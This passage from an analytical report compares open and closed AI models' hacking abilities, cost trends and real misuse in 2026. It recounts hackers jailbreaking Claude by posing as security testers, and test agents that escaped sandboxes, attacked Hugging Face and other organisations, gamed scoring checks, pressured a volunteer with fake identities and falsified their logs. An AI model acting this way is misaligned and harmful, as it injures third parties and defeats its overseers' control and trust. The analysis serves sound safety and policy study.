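These scores do not give a lag in months, but older scores help to estimate it. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a social media post that puts GPT-5.5 at 40.7 per cent on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview at 57.2. If those scores are comparable with the newer ones, Kimi K3 was still below the level GPT-5.5 had reached three months earlier, while the top score for a closed model had risen by about 20 points or more. The 44-point gap in July was therefore so large partly because the leading closed models had just improved quickly.

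The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may explain the poor result. This is plausible because closed models often refuse to write attacks, so they provide few examples to imitate.

The difference between Kimi K3 and the US models would be smaller for attackers than the scores suggest. AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

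Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models managed six or seven. An attacker can make up for an unreliable model by trying again. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. But The Last Ones has no defenders, and in a real company failed attempts might alert them. Repetition also helps little with a task the model cannot do at all.

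### The November experiment

In November 2026, the magazine Wired reported an experiment in which an open model came much closer to a leading closed one. The testing company Vals AI ran the experiment on two simulated company networks. In the easier one, a model had to break in through a public website. In the harder one, it had to get into one company's network and use that access to reach another company's.

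According to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026), OpenAI's Daybreak, which is available only to trusted partners, achieved 81 per cent of the goals on average in hacking tests, and a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with Daybreak and $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model.

The gap was wider in the harder network than on average. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 goals there (87 per cent) and DeepSeek 21 (68 per cent). If the averages give both networks equal weight, DeepSeek must have done slightly better in the easier one, with about 78 per cent against 75 per cent for OpenAI's model.

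### Why the results differ

Several of these tests include Kimi K3, so its scores help show how much of the difference in results comes from the tests and how much from newer models. The last row of the table comes from Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a different test by the same company.

| Test | Task | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, July | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 32% | 76% on average |
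| The Last Ones, July | Cross a simulated network | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |
| Vals AI's network experiment, November | Break into two simulated networks | 38% | 81% (Daybreak) |
| CyberBench, November | Make programs crash, and repair flaws | 75% | 78% (GPT-6 Sol) |

Kimi K3 was about as far behind in the November network experiment as it had been in July, so the experiment does not contradict the earlier assessment. The gap shrank because newer open models did better. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63 per cent, even though Moonshot had reduced its offensive abilities before release, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

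The small gap on CyberBench has other causes. Finding an input that crashes a program is much easier than taking over a network, and almost half of the 48 entries scored between 70 and 81 per cent. Vals AI also counts a refusal as a failure. The ordinary version of Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55 per cent, while a version marked "CVP", apparently meant for verified security workers, scored 75 per cent. Refusals probably also explain why GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored only 41 per cent.

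Test rankings also depend on which models are included. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* (2026) describes a test by the Israeli company A Security in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted flaws per run. It beat all five closed models tested, but these came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic.

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Zhipu had published GLM-5.3's weights in August, so if the claim is right, an open model matched Mythos after about four months. But Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in making open models look dangerous.

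The security company Irregular found in October that GLM-5.3 could complete only 3 of 13 attack scenarios. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) says this followed a progression Irregular had seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By that comparison, open-weight models could lag closed ones by as much as eight months.

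Irregular also found that some tests overstate what models can do. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 used code it had memorised in training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot a planted flaw without much analysis. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it does not necessarily inflate open models' scores more than closed models' scores.

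Overall, open models seem to be roughly four to eight months behind at hacking, less on simple tasks and more on difficult attacks. In Commey's model, an average wait of that length would mean a yearly substitution rate of 1.5 to 3, well above the 0.95 baseline for sophisticated adversaries. None of these tests measures the lag in biology or persuasion.

### Falling costs help both small and large developers

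People could also get a capable model by training one themselves, which becomes cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this does not let small developers catch up with large ones. They write a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)).

Here *i* is the money spent on computing power for training, *f_h* gives the amount of computation it buys, and *f_a* gives the performance that computation produces. Cheaper chips improve *f_h* and better training methods improve *f_a*. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

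These improvements have two effects:

- **The access effect:** a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it.
- **The performance effect:** a given amount of money buys better performance over time, so the largest spenders improve as well.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that chips' computation per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months. Together these trends would halve the cost of training about every six and a half months. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.2 million three years later. But a company spending $100 million at that point could train a model that would have cost about $4.5 billion three years earlier.

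At the same rates, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be about 3.6 years behind. Language models may improve at a different rate, but that alone can't explain why the measured lag is so much shorter. The most likely explanation is that a few well-funded companies train large models and then publish the weights. The lag therefore depends on those companies' decisions, and it could grow from months to years if all of them stopped publishing.

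Falling costs preserve the leaders' advantage but do not by themselves increase it. According to Pilz and colleagues, it grows when leaders increase their spending faster than others or keep better methods secret. The computation used for the largest models doubled about every six months from 2010. If chips improved at the rate above, spending on those models must have nearly tripled each year. A university with a fixed budget would fall further behind even if it knew the same methods.

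The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more barely improves them. Some kinds of misuse may be similar. If a weapon takes a certain level of skill to make, small groups will eventually be able to afford a model with that skill, however far ahead the leaders are. But when AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small advantage can bring most of the reward.

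### What it takes to run a large model

Someone who downloads a model doesn't have to pay to train it but still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3 reportedly has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to 4 bits each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes but may make the model slightly worse.

A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed weights alone would fill ten such chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so a realistic minimum is probably two servers with eight chips each. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, the 16 chips would cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 for a year of continuous use. Holding the weights on gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each would take 44 cards.

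A criminal gang or a medium-sized company could therefore run Kimi K3, but hardly any household could. Most individuals would still depend on a company to run it for them, though they could switch hosts, which users of a closed model often cannot do.

Smaller models are much easier to run. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, needs only about 14 gigabytes of memory when compressed in the same way, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. It scored 68 per cent on CyberBench, not far below Kimi K3's 75. The gap would probably be larger on harder tests.

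The number of agents people can run is much more unequal than their access to the weights. A data centre with 100,000 H200 chips could hold 6,250 copies of Kimi K3, and each copy could work on several tasks at once. Low prices help people with little money somewhat. AISI estimates that a long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, someone could make about 840 attempts with DeepSeek or 12 with Claude.

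### Whether three companies control business use

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) says in its summary for search engines that three providers "control 88% of enterprise AI API usage". An API is a connection through which a company's software sends requests to a hosted model. The article itself attributes the figure to Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, and says the figure covers only US companies and software already in regular use.

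The figure comes from Menlo's 2025 report, so it predates the open models that narrowed the lag in 2026. It does not cover consumers or other countries, and it may miss companies that run open models on their own hardware. It is reasonable evidence that a few companies dominated one important market, but not that they control 88 per cent of all business use of AI. The article's author works for Reflection, which signed an open letter in favour of open weights.

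A company can also have a large market share without controlling the market. Customers who can easily switch to an open model have some protection against higher prices or new restrictions, though much less if the open models are not good enough for their work.

### Models that the public cannot use

Measuring from release dates understates the lag, because a laboratory can use a model internally before releasing it. If a laboratory used a model internally for three months, and an open model matched it four to seven months after release, users of the open model would be seven to ten months behind the laboratory.

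Laboratories withhold some models from general release. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic had still not made Mythos Preview generally available in November 2026, seven months after selected organisations first got it. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, and offered it only to selected customers. Days later, the reports on Vals AI's experiment compared DeepSeek with an older OpenAI model. Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, warns in Mediafax's account that US laboratories may also have stronger systems they have not released at all.

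Comparing open and closed models therefore gives only a minimum for how far the public is behind the laboratories. The difference matters most if a laboratory uses its unreleased model to build the next one, because its lead then helps it move further ahead.

### A constant lag when progress speeds up

A constant lag leaves the public further behind when progress speeds up, as in the earlier example of delayed public release. The next table applies the same calculation to AISI's range of four to seven months, again treating capability as a single number. The doubling times are only examples.

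| Capability doubles every | Leaders' advantage with a four-month lag | Leaders' advantage with a seven-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

The leaders' advantage can grow even while open models' lag shrinks. The middle of AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months for the 2025 models to 5.5 months in 2026. If the doubling time had fallen from 8 months to 4 over the same period, the leaders' advantage would have risen from 2 times to 2.6 times. A shorter lag is therefore poor evidence that the gap in power between ordinary people and the laboratories is narrowing.

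The leaders' advantage matters most for the danger that a small group will dominate everyone else. The danger of an attack by one person depends more on when a dangerous capability first appears in a model that anyone can download. A lag of four to seven months gives defenders about that long to prepare after the capability first appears in a closed model. Faster progress would not necessarily shorten this period, but more new dangers would appear during it, while software repairs and air filters would take just as long to install.

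## Incidents of human misuse and of AI agents acting unprompted

By November 2026, people had used both closed and open models in real cyberattacks, and AI agents had attacked real companies without being told to. The claim that people, not machines, are the near-term danger fits the known damage well. It fits the newest models less well, because most recorded misuse involved weaker models, while the unprompted attacks mostly involved some of the strongest.

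### Espionage through a hosted model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. They chose the targets, which included technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while the hackers mostly approved the important steps. The hackers broke into a handful of the targets and stole data.

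Claude's training should have stopped it from helping. The hackers got around this by posing as security company employees who were testing defences. Anthropic hosted the model, so it eventually noticed the sustained activity. It spent ten days mapping the operation, closed accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. Claude had also hindered them by accident. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, including login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

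The provider could stop the campaign because it hosted the model, but it did so only after several break-ins. It is unclear whether the attackers then moved to another company's model, as it is for the state-linked attackers whom OpenAI had cut off.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, by which time misuse of Claude had become more varied. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.

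Some of the attackers used stolen access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a hosted model. One stolen key worked for about three weeks. A provider can cut off a customer it recognises as dangerous, but a thief using a stolen key appears to be the key's owner.

Anthropic says that a state spy, several criminals and a politically motivated hacker each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. The experiments on uplift suggested that agents would even out people's skills in this way. In these cases the attackers caught up, and their victims had not necessarily gained anything comparable.

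### Attacks with DeepSeek and a free hacking tool

In August 2026 the Taiwanese research company TeamT5 reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and writing malicious software. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), DeepSeek's models are popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and users can customise them. But the researchers could not always tell which model an attacker had used.

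The increase is weak evidence about open weights in particular. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also names Claude Code and ChatGPT. The security company Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state hackers who attacked targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, using DeepSeek for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. The groups' attacks might also have increased without AI, and a count of attacks does not measure the damage.

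In October, the American security company CrowdStrike described a larger campaign by a group it links to China and calls Vapor Panda. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence firms. AI agents running mainly on DeepSeek chose the commands, while a human operator set the goals and stepped in at decision points, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

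CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations after breaking in. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports about 140 compromised targets, including cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attack had worked. It also quotes a CrowdStrike executive as saying that human hackers typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while the agents sometimes exceeded 1,500.

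Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a free program that lets AI agents plan and carry out an attack once a person has set the goal. ARTEX contains no model, so users connect it to one of their choice. Its developer published it in July 2026 as a security testing tool and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. Vapor Panda was still able to start using it nine days later because copies were circulating. Copies of a model's published weights would also stay in circulation after its developer withdrew them.

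The FBI warned in November that ARTEX lets people with very little technical skill attack many targets at once. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable and cheap and showed no obvious safeguards when users described an attack as a security test. The FBI also cited attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike found attacks on South Korean financial institutions and thinks one person in China probably carried them out. If these are the same attacks, one person probably did serious damage, though far less than the catastrophes that worry Bostrom.

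The European Commission also confirmed an attack that used a publicly available AI tool. It detected the attack on 22 October and took several applications offline as a precaution. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) says the Commission would not name a culprit and had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole.

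These attacks are weaker evidence about open weights because we don't know where the models ran. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but people can also use its models through hosted services, and it is unclear whether Vapor Panda used one. If it did, the host could have noticed the attack and cut it off. Amazon found other ARTEX users stealing access keys and using them to pay for the AI that searched for more keys, so at least some attackers relied on hosted models. But when a model's weights are published, an attacker banned by one host can still run the model elsewhere.

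The number of AI attacks is also hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that tools like ARTEX "trade stealth for speed". They produce so much traffic that they are easier to detect, though future tools may be quieter. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended. Some of that increase may have come from investigators learning what to look for.

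In July, hundreds of AI agents attacked a company with no person directing them. Google's researchers later said they had seen no evidence of fully autonomous hacking, which may be true of the spies and criminals they track.

### Agents that attacked without instructions

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a test of hacking ability using tens of thousands of AI agents. Each was supposed to break into a piece of test software alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

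Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Many of the agents that joined had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. They soon found a shortcut to the correct answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to check how they had got them, so they looked for a way to fool the check. Wijk and his co-investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The attack was apparently unnecessary, because OpenAI had not built such a check.

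Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

The UK institute AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought several attempts had come close to succeeding.

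AISI's own security staff discovered the activity on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking, so the test did not resemble ordinary use. Nor did all the models behave alike:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
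| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine runs are about a fifth of the runs with Mythos 5, but this is not a general rate of misbehaviour. A single agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and some later agents reused accounts and material it had left online.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation found similar cases. Kimi K3, an open model, also broke out of one of AISI's test environments, though Ding and Anderson say it did not try to attack other companies.

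### Whether the agents have drives

The July incidents support Omohundro's reasoning more than his specific predictions, such as self-preservation and gaining resources. The agents deceived people, cooperated and hid evidence without being told to, because doing so helped with the task or seemed to. The security researcher Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" (Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*), presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

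Self-preservation is harder to find. The large joint projects at OpenAI were about getting a passing score and had no clear connection with survival. Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do that.

Impossible tasks explain part of the behaviour. AISI had also misconfigured some of its instructions, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to exceed its limits to solve the exercise. But in other runs an agent exceeded its limits even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. Most agents did not behave this way. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent joined the message board. A reader's comment on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*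 quotes a passage about an agent that judged the plan malicious and decided not to take part.

Training may explain the behaviour better than a general drive to seek power. One of the models in OpenAI's test was an internal model that the company calls highly persistent. If training rewards a model for passing tests by whatever means work, the model may learn to cheat without having any such drive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If a faulty reward caused it, developers could probably remove it by correcting the reward, but if it follows from pursuing hard goals competently, it will keep coming back as agents improve.

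The evidence about motives also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of what individual agents wrote and did. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. The agents under investigation had also tried to falsify these records, and had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of those examined. AISI could not establish whether its agent knew that the people it was deceiving were real.

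The claim that the danger is "misuse, not drives" is therefore still defensible if "drives" means a will to survive or to gain power, but an AI system can do serious harm even when no person wants it to.

### Where misuse and machine behaviour meet

Although the espionage campaign is classed as human misuse and the Hugging Face attack as agents acting unprompted, in both cases people gave agents a goal and the agents chose most of the steps. The spies wanted to break into their targets, whereas OpenAI's staff wanted a test result and had no wish to harm Hugging Face.

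Many cases fall between human misuse and agents acting unprompted. The ShinyHunters affiliates wanted to steal, but they often searched the internet for anyone with weak defences, and in one large theft AI agents did nearly all the work. If such an agent shut down a hospital that its owner had never heard of, the owner would be guilty of misuse, although nobody had decided to attack it. A careless but honest person could cause the same damage by giving an agent a difficult task and no limits.

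Honest people greatly outnumber malicious ones, so even rare unprompted attacks by their agents could matter as much as deliberate attacks. Suppose one user in a million is malicious, and one agent task in a hundred million ends in an unprompted attack. If a billion people each gave agents a thousand tasks a year, there would be a thousand malicious users and about ten thousand unprompted attacks a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the case for spreading AI widely cannot rest only on most people being decent, since decent people's agents can also do harm.

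### Why dispersal affects them differently

Keeping a model away from malicious people reduces misuse, but it does not make the model behave better for the people who still have access. The unprompted attacks in July happened at OpenAI, AISI and in Anthropic's security tests, where a few trusted people were using models with some safeguards turned off.

| Who has the model | Deliberate misuse | Unprompted attacks |
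| --- | --- | --- |
| A few trusted organisations | Most attackers cannot get it, unless they steal it | They can still happen, and at a very large scale |
| Everyone, through a provider | More malicious users, but the provider can ban those it finds | More chances for an accident, but the provider can correct the model for everyone |
| Everyone, with the weights | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can cut them off | More chances for an accident, and faulty copies stay in use, though outsiders can study the fault |

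Concentrating so many agents in one company probably made the Hugging Face attack larger. Few users could afford to launch tens of thousands of agents at once, and these agents found each other because they shared a company system. Spreading the same agents over thousands of owners would make them less likely to find each other. They still could, since one agent in AISI's test left public messages inviting other agents to work with it.

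The UK incident is also some evidence that ordinary people can act as a check. The volunteer who rejected the malicious code needed only authority over the project and enough suspicion to say no. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure environment built for dangerous software. This is encouraging for software projects, which let people inspect a change before accepting it, but less so for attacks that a company's staff don't notice or harms that nobody gets a chance to refuse.

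### Who can see misuse

Companies that host models can look for misuse in their own records. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated checks and investigations to find and ban 832 accounts that broke its rules on hacking. No company has comparable records of what people do with a model on their own computers. If someone runs DeepSeek at home to plan an attack, outsiders usually learn of it only if the attack leaves traces, and even then they may not be able to identify the model.

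The known cases involving open models probably overrepresent careless attackers, because attackers who hide their tools better are much less likely to appear in reports. For example, CrowdStrike recovered records of Vapor Panda's instructions to its agents, and researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the open internet.

Suppose providers discover half of all serious misuse of hosted models, while outsiders discover one in twenty cases involving models that attackers run themselves. Ten known cases of each kind would then mean 20 actual cases involving hosted models and 200 involving models that attackers run. Nobody knows the true detection rates, so the greater number of published reports about hosted models doesn't show that they are more dangerous or that open models are safe.

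The gap could be even wider in biology. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked research with the potential to lead to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. A person doing the same research with an open model might leave no trace until they ordered materials or released something.

AI companies' records are least likely to reveal misuse by the companies themselves. Anthropic's September report describes customers who used Claude to build systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. If an AI company's leaders did this with their own model, they would control the records and decide what to publish. The lack of such cases in company reports is therefore very weak evidence that small groups will not use AI to take power.

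Unprompted attacks are probably easiest to find in tests, because testers keep detailed logs and have a reason to read them. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But most people who give an agent a task look only at the result, which might be good even if the agent caused harm along the way.

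## What happened when models were restricted and when they were opened

In 2026 some AI developers limited their most powerful models to selected users while others published theirs, sometimes within weeks of each other. We can look at what happened after each decision, but we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had published Claude Mythos Preview, or if Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 private.

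### Mythos Preview and its partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected defenders use Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox figures come closest to a before-and-after comparison, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

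Anthropic itself used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People checked 1,752 of those rated serious and confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had repaired 75.

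Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because maintainers usually get 90 days to repair a flaw before it becomes public. It also admitted that maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of repairs strange and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

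By November there were still few recorded repairs. The security company VulnCheck follows the public ledger of Anthropic's open-source search, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives these figures:

| Open-source search | 8 September | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as repaired | 202 | 217 |
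| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

Nobody has verified most of the 37,966 findings, so comparing them with the 217 repairs is unfair, though VulnCheck calls the repair record a staggering failure. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* puts the verified flaws from the open-source search at 5,500 by October, so the ledger shows repairs for about 4 per cent of them. The ledger probably misses some repairs, because VulnCheck found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, and companies often publish such entries together with a repair. Even if all 442 had been repaired, that would be only 8 per cent of the verified flaws.

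Most of the flaws were in the partners' own software. Partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher because its survey reached only some partners. But verified flaws may not have been repaired, and there is no public ledger for the partners' code.

Companies can usually fix their own code faster than volunteers can handle a stranger's report. In May, Anthropic said that customers of Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and suggests repairs, had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already available to the public. Those flaws may have been easier to fix than the ones in the open-source search. Still, where repairs are the bottleneck, releasing a good model widely may protect more software than limiting the best model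 to a few users.

The slow repairs also meant that defenders gained less from their head start. In September, when Anthropic claimed that the downloadable GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos, the company's ledger listed only about 200 repairs. If the claim was right, attackers could by then use a comparable model to search for the remaining flaws. This fits the result in Commey's model that faster repairs can help more than a longer head start.

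VulnCheck also reports that attackers have used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws and concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be true, but we would also expect few attacks if giving the model to defenders first had worked.

### Organisations without access

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such organisations makes sense when places are limited, but it excludes nearly all small firms. A small hospital benefits only if its software supplier is a partner or someone reports the flaw to that supplier, and the hospital must still install the fix. Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers"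 would need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the 200 members were one in a thousand of those who would need them.

Many volunteer maintainers received reports of flaws but no access to the model. In October Anthropic launched a service that sends reports to projects that ask for them, which leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the burden this puts on them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe security flaws. VulnCheck adds that they rated six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine. One project is a small sample, but each false report takes up a volunteer's time.

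Also in October, Anthropic widened access by creating three tiers. Open-source maintainers and security researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply for the first. Only organisations can apply for the second, which allows authorised practice attacks. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic vets this tier's members with the US government, so a foreign electricity company may need Washington's approval as well as Anthropic's.

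OpenAI also gave defenders early access to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the first users in September were vetted participants in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In November OpenAI offered *GPT‑6 Cyber* through the same programme, having trained it to stay within the limits researchers set.

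The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, which is hard to compare with Anthropic's 200 organisations because it counts people. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and dealt with 948 in the core of the Linux operating system. The trade publication CyberScoop reported that the owners had patched all of them, while TechCrunch reported only that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 possible Linux flaws. The bug hunt cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per Linux flaw if it covered only those. Sending a patch with each report leaves maintainers less to do, although they still have to check it.

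Some security researchers complained to TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak's defensive tier put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open models with the safeguards removed. In Commey's model, release is the better choice when attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, which is the situation these researchers describe.

### Kimi K3 and the partial retreat

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. In the release notes, Moonshot warned that the model might make unexpected decisions for users when instructions were unclear, and advised them to set explicit limits. Moonshot could not make people who ran their own copies follow this advice.

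The most visible effects of publishing Kimi K3 were on politics and business. It came close to the leading American models on some tasks at a much lower price, which alarmed investors and officials in Washington. Most reported attacks with open models in the following months used DeepSeek. This is weak evidence that publishing Kimi K3 was harmless, because outsiders often can't tell which model an attacker used. Attackers who already had a cheaper open model may also have seen little reason to switch.

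By October Moonshot had become more cautious. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed hacking-related material from the model's training data, while keeping the model's general programming skills. The Indian Express reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified the results.

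The filtered model lost about a tenth of its score but still did better than Kimi K3. With filtering, hacking ability still rose from one of Moonshot's open models to the next, but by less. A skilled user could also train the model further on some of the missing data. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that rule, it could still publish a model with any ability that a closed model already has, including abilities that most attackers do not yet have.

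Other Chinese developers made different choices. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Alibaba's decision matters more for dispersal, since Qwen had been among the most downloaded families of open models. Zhipu warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. This small defender-first release shows that a developer can help defenders first and still publish the weights.

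China also moved towards restriction in October, when its commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. According to The Indian Express, the draft would also restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. Ding and Anderson add that language models the government considers "world-leading" could face limits on their use abroad. Weights on a public website are available in every country, so an export ban on a model would in practice ban publishing its weights.

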